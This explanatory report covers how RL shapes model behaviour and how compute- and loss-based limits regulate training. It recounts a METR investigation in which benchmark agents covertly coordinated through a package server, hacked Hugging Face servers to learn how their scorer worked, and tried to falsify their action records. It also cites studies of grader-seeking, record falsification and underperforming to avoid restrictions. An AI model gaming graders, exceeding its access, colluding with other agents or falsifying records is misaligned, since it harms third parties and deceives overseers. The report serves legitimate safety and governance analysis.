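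The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then faced a task it couldn't complete without that tool. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had read that graders reward honesty or task completion. This made little difference for the early checkpoint.

This is the best evidence so far that RL can make a model care more about its grader, but it comes from one model family, and the checkpoints had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues cite less direct evidence from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. That figure doesn't show how often the awareness changed what the model did.

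### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. The agents had no internet access and were supposed to work separately. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages through a shared server for software packages, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

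Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. Submitting those flags would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked nothing else. However, the ExploitGym paper describes a scorer that also checks whether the agent used the right vulnerability. The agents assumed that OpenAI's scorer did the same and spent days looking for a way to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers.

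This motive resembles the grader-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, but METR's report can't show that RL produced it. The seven questions OpenAI and METR agreed on did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators also couldn't run the research model to see what changed its behaviour.

METR's report includes two guesses about how training affected the agents' behavior. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned to collaborate in some training tasks, which could explain why they took instructions from one another. METR also noticed that agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their chains of thought. METR suggests that they may have learned this from RL, since OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, but that they may also have picked it up from the ExploitGym paper or general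 knowledge.

OpenAI's evidence about training is more direct. The first improvised message board appeared during an RL run in May 2026, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. In a run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when agents generalised from tasks in which they were allowed to work together. Training then reinforced it, which OpenAI thinks probably made agents think of a message board more readily during the tests. OpenAI is more cautious about the growth in cheating and probing, which it says "may have contributed".

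So RL is a plausible cause, but OpenAI has no comparison run of the same model trained without those rewards. Part of the rise could also reflect growing skill at finding exploits rather than a greater tendency to use them.

The test conditions also had a very large effect on whether models acted on any habits RL had taught them. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. In the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one commenter called the benchmark itself a significant cause, because agents were told to hack and warned that only one method counted, and many had no honest way to succeed. OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during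 these tasks could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

The agents' reasoning stayed readable. They wrote openly about cheating, and some wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to join. OpenAI was not monitoring chains of thought in these tests, but it estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

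METR wants AI companies to investigate what motives led to the most serious incidents and how training produced those motives, preferably with outside researchers. It has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Can RL make models safer?

RL is also one of the main ways to train a model to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests, because developers can reward these responses just as they reward correct answers in mathematics. After the incident, OpenAI paused RL on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. But part of its remedy is more RL, with new graders that reward agents for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and new environments that train them to distrust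 unauthorised instructions from other agents.

The effect of rewarding an agent for stopping on broken tasks depends on the size of the reward. Suppose that an agent can solve 20% of sound tasks and can cheat successfully on 5% of broken ones, and that either success earns a reward of 1. If stopping earns nothing, the agent always earns more on average by continuing. If stopping on a broken task earns 0.25, the agent does better to stop once it is more than 50% sure that the task is broken. If stopping on a broken task earns 1, that threshold falls to about 17%, and the agent will abandon many sound tasks that it might have solved. The developer also has to know which tasks are broken, or the grader will reward the wrong choice.

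Safety training had mixed results on o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a late checkpoint from capability-focused RL with the model that OpenAI released:

| Test | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after | Metagaming before | Metagaming after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records under pressure | 95.2% | 0.7% | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 1.7% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 54.5% |
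| Impossible coding task | – | – | 62.1% | 58.3% |

The large apparent improvement in the first row has two possible explanations. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to act honestly in tests like this one and to stop writing down its thoughts about the checker. OpenAI was still working on ways to tell these apart. The comparison also covers all the training between the two versions, so RL may not fully explain the improvement in the first row or the worse result in the second.

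The order of training may also matter. OpenAI saw reasoning about rewards increase again when it gave models more capability training after safety training, though it has not studied this in depth.

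## What does a shift to RL change for limits on AI training?

Some AI laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. Compute is only a rough sign of capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. RL makes compute a less reliable sign, because a fairly small amount of RL can make a model much more capable.

### What the laws count

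The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers that exceed it must publish a report on each new model they release, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

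Compute used for RL counts under both laws. California's definition adds up the compute for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. Recital 111 of the EU Act includes compute for everything intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL clearly fits that description, though the recital doesn't name it.

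Both laws count the compute used for rollouts, because rollouts are part of RL. The laws differ when a developer trains one model on text that another model wrote. The EU recital covers the compute used to write that text, while California's definition doesn't mention it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on 10 trillion tokens that a larger model wrote. If the larger model uses 200 billion parameters per token, writing those tokens took another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the new model over the EU threshold.

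RL is also harder to measure in FLOP than pretraining. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers can multiply GPU-hours by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed they achieved, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. If an RL run takes 50 million GPU-hours on H100s and achieves 5% of peak speed, it uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. At 41% of peak speed, which is typical of pretraining, the estimate would be 7.4 × 10^25. A developer therefore needs to measure the speed achieved during the RL run itself.

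Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a developer's obligations if its changes use more than about a third of the original training compute. By the earlier estimate, R1-Zero's RL used 0.5% of its base model's pretraining compute, so a company that did the same to another developer's model would be far below that threshold.

### More capability under the same threshold

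DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and R1-Zero's RL together took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. The RL added little to that total but raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. A rule based on total compute would treat the models before and after RL as nearly the same.

California's higher threshold has a similar problem with the newest models. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including RL, so they apparently fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model, even though some of them advanced the frontier. Better algorithms will make such models more common. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now train an equally capable model with about 10^26 FLOP.

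This also matters for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough, or may soon be. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than assumed under Plan A, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, which nobody outside the companies knows.

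The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users, and it can change the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. Lowering the thresholds would cover more of the capable models, but also many that pose little risk.

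### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mainly make use of the resulting intelligence (Pachocki, 2026). He therefore wants developers to compare their models instead by pretraining loss, or by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

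*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. At that level, a model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 50%, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. He also expects that by then current alignment checks will work less well and models will recognise tests more often. Developers would commit to keeping their models' loss above an agreed level until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and would then set the next limit.

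Loss has an advantage over compute here. If a developer finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with a third of the compute, the FLOP count falls but the loss stays the same. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers loss for this reason and notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Pachocki adds that the measure works no matter how much of the research AI does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed common limits and connected them to the White House Accords, under which AI companies had agreed to establish safety standards.

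Loss is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their averages are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and several OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments are easy. The companies would still need to use the same test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

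### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

The most important change is that loss does not measure the capability RL adds. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) explains that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a lower capability score, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, not the most. A model with a low loss is probably capable, but one with a higher loss may be just as capable after enough RL.

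Kaplan's next objection is that developers could manipulate the figure by changing training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as useful, with almost no downside. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that one could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If such a model gave every token containing a Z a probability of e^−20, and 1% of the test's tokens contained one, its average loss would rise by about 0.19, from 0.69 to 0.88, which is roughly GPT-4.5's level. An inspector who looked at individual tokens would easily catch this, but subtler tricks could be hard to find. Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, except by deliberate sabotage on a known test.

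Finally, Kaplan worries that companies could respond to a limit by pretraining smaller models and using more RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and, according to 凤凰网科技, has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Capability might then jump when the limit ended, or when someone stole the methods.

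This last worry is plausible, but nobody has measured how large the effect would be. OpenAI saw complex cheating increase during one RL run, while o3 showed very little successful cheating in another. Developers also use RL to train models to be honest. A limit might do little harm if it moved compute from pretraining to well-checked environments, but it could do a lot if it led companies to rush out thousands of poor ones.

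A limit on loss would also limit how much RL could improve language models, if they behave like the chess models described earlier. In those experiments, models with a higher pretraining loss generally did worse after RL, and those with less pretraining improved more slowly. But the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, at nearly the same loss, shows that RL can still produce large gains under such a limit.

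Pachocki's case is stronger for surprising capabilities than for capability in general. Companies choose the tasks for RL, so they have some idea of which skills to test afterwards. This fits Ord's hypothesis that RL produces fewer surprises than pretraining, but the Hugging Face attack showed that agents can still surprise the company that trained them.

### What else should a limit measure?

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues report that one of the problems he listed with his idea was that it neglects progress outside pretraining. Kaplan supports publishing loss and would add three measurements: a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants independent auditors working inside the companies, because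 outsiders can't test unreleased models.

| Measure | Registers better pretraining methods? | Registers more RL? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Yes, but the increase may be tiny | Better algorithms make any fixed threshold outdated |
| Pretraining loss | Yes | No | Developers need a common test and could worsen their scores on purpose |
| Capability after training | Yes | Yes | Results depend on the test and on how long the model may think |

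Kaplan's other two measurements also have problems. A model may hide its ability to evade monitoring if it recognises that it is being tested. The effect of AI on research is hard to estimate even with access to a company's data, as METR's wide range of results for Anthropic showed.

Kaplan would combine these measurements with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. The rule would apply whether the model improved through RL or better pretraining, and it would cover models used only internally. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, but delaying pretraining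 does not by itself stop RL on existing models.

Others would limit research more broadly. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers caps on compute, with delays in deployment as his second choice. He argues that a limit on individual models lets a company keep improving its algorithms. A cap on all the compute used for research would cover RL and experiments as well as pretraining, so companies would gain nothing by moving work from one to another. Larsen and colleagues consider a simple loss limit worthwhile but weaker than other proposals, and would accept it as part of a larger system.

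### Who can afford a dangerous capability?

None of the training thresholds counts the compute a model uses after release. In MIRI's data on science questions, writing about 14 times as many tokens made up for a tenfold difference in training compute. So a model well below the EU threshold can sometimes perform like one close to it if the user pays for longer thinking.

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that if progress depends on spending on inference, the first systems with a new ability would be expensive to run, so at first only governments and rich companies could use them widely. Anyone who stole a model's weights would also need enough chips to run it, and publishing the weights would benefit most people less than if the model were cheap to run. Society would have some time to prepare between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its widespread use.

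That time may be short. If prices keep falling as fast as Epoch AI estimates, a dangerous task that costs $1 million at first would cost $1,000 about three to four years later. A well-funded attacker could pay the $1 million without waiting for the price to fall.

High running costs also affect safety testing. Tillman argues that compute extrapolation, a model's ability to keep improving when it uses more compute per task than it did in training, makes dangerous capabilities much harder to test for. If a model stops improving at 100,000 tokens, a test at that length shows nearly everything it can do by thinking longer. If it keeps improving, testers have no obvious point at which to stop. Tillman suspects that some models could keep improving at 1,000 to a million times their training limit, or without limit.

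An evaluator with $10,000 and 100 tasks can spend $100 on each, while an attacker with $10,000 can spend all of it on one target. The evaluation would then provide little evidence about what that attack could achieve, even though both had the same budget.

Ord and Tillman are making arguments, not reporting measurements of dangerous capabilities. MIRI's figures support the general idea that more thinking can replace training, but they come from science questions. Evaluators could test Tillman's claim by running the same model with, for example, $10, $100 and $1,000 per task and publishing all three scores. Scores that were still rising at $1,000 would be a reason not to treat the last one as the model's limit.

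### What could developers disclose about RL?

Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute. For RL, the most useful figures would be both FLOP and GPU-hours, since either alone can mislead, and the number and average length of rollouts. Scores at several points in an RL run, with the thinking budget held fixed, would show how much the model gained from RL. Regulators could then see whether a small addition to total compute had produced a large change in ability.

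Auditors inside a company could check the compute figures against its records. Checks from outside would be harder, because generating rollouts looks much like answering customers' questions. A monitor that saw only chip activity might not be able to tell which a data centre was doing.

Companies could also report how many environments they use, how many had faulty graders, and whether any grader scored the chain of thought. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to let them report incidents. How much the public learns will depend on the terms of these arrangements. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of the company, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted parts. METR also published a table of the evidence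 it could and could not discuss.

Auditors would need to read samples of the rollouts themselves, because a faulty grader records cheating as success. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen rollouts and found no cheating, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. In a run the size of R1-Zero's, there could still be up to about 5,300 cases of cheating, so they would also have to search for suspicious rollouts, such as sudden successes on tasks the model had always failed.
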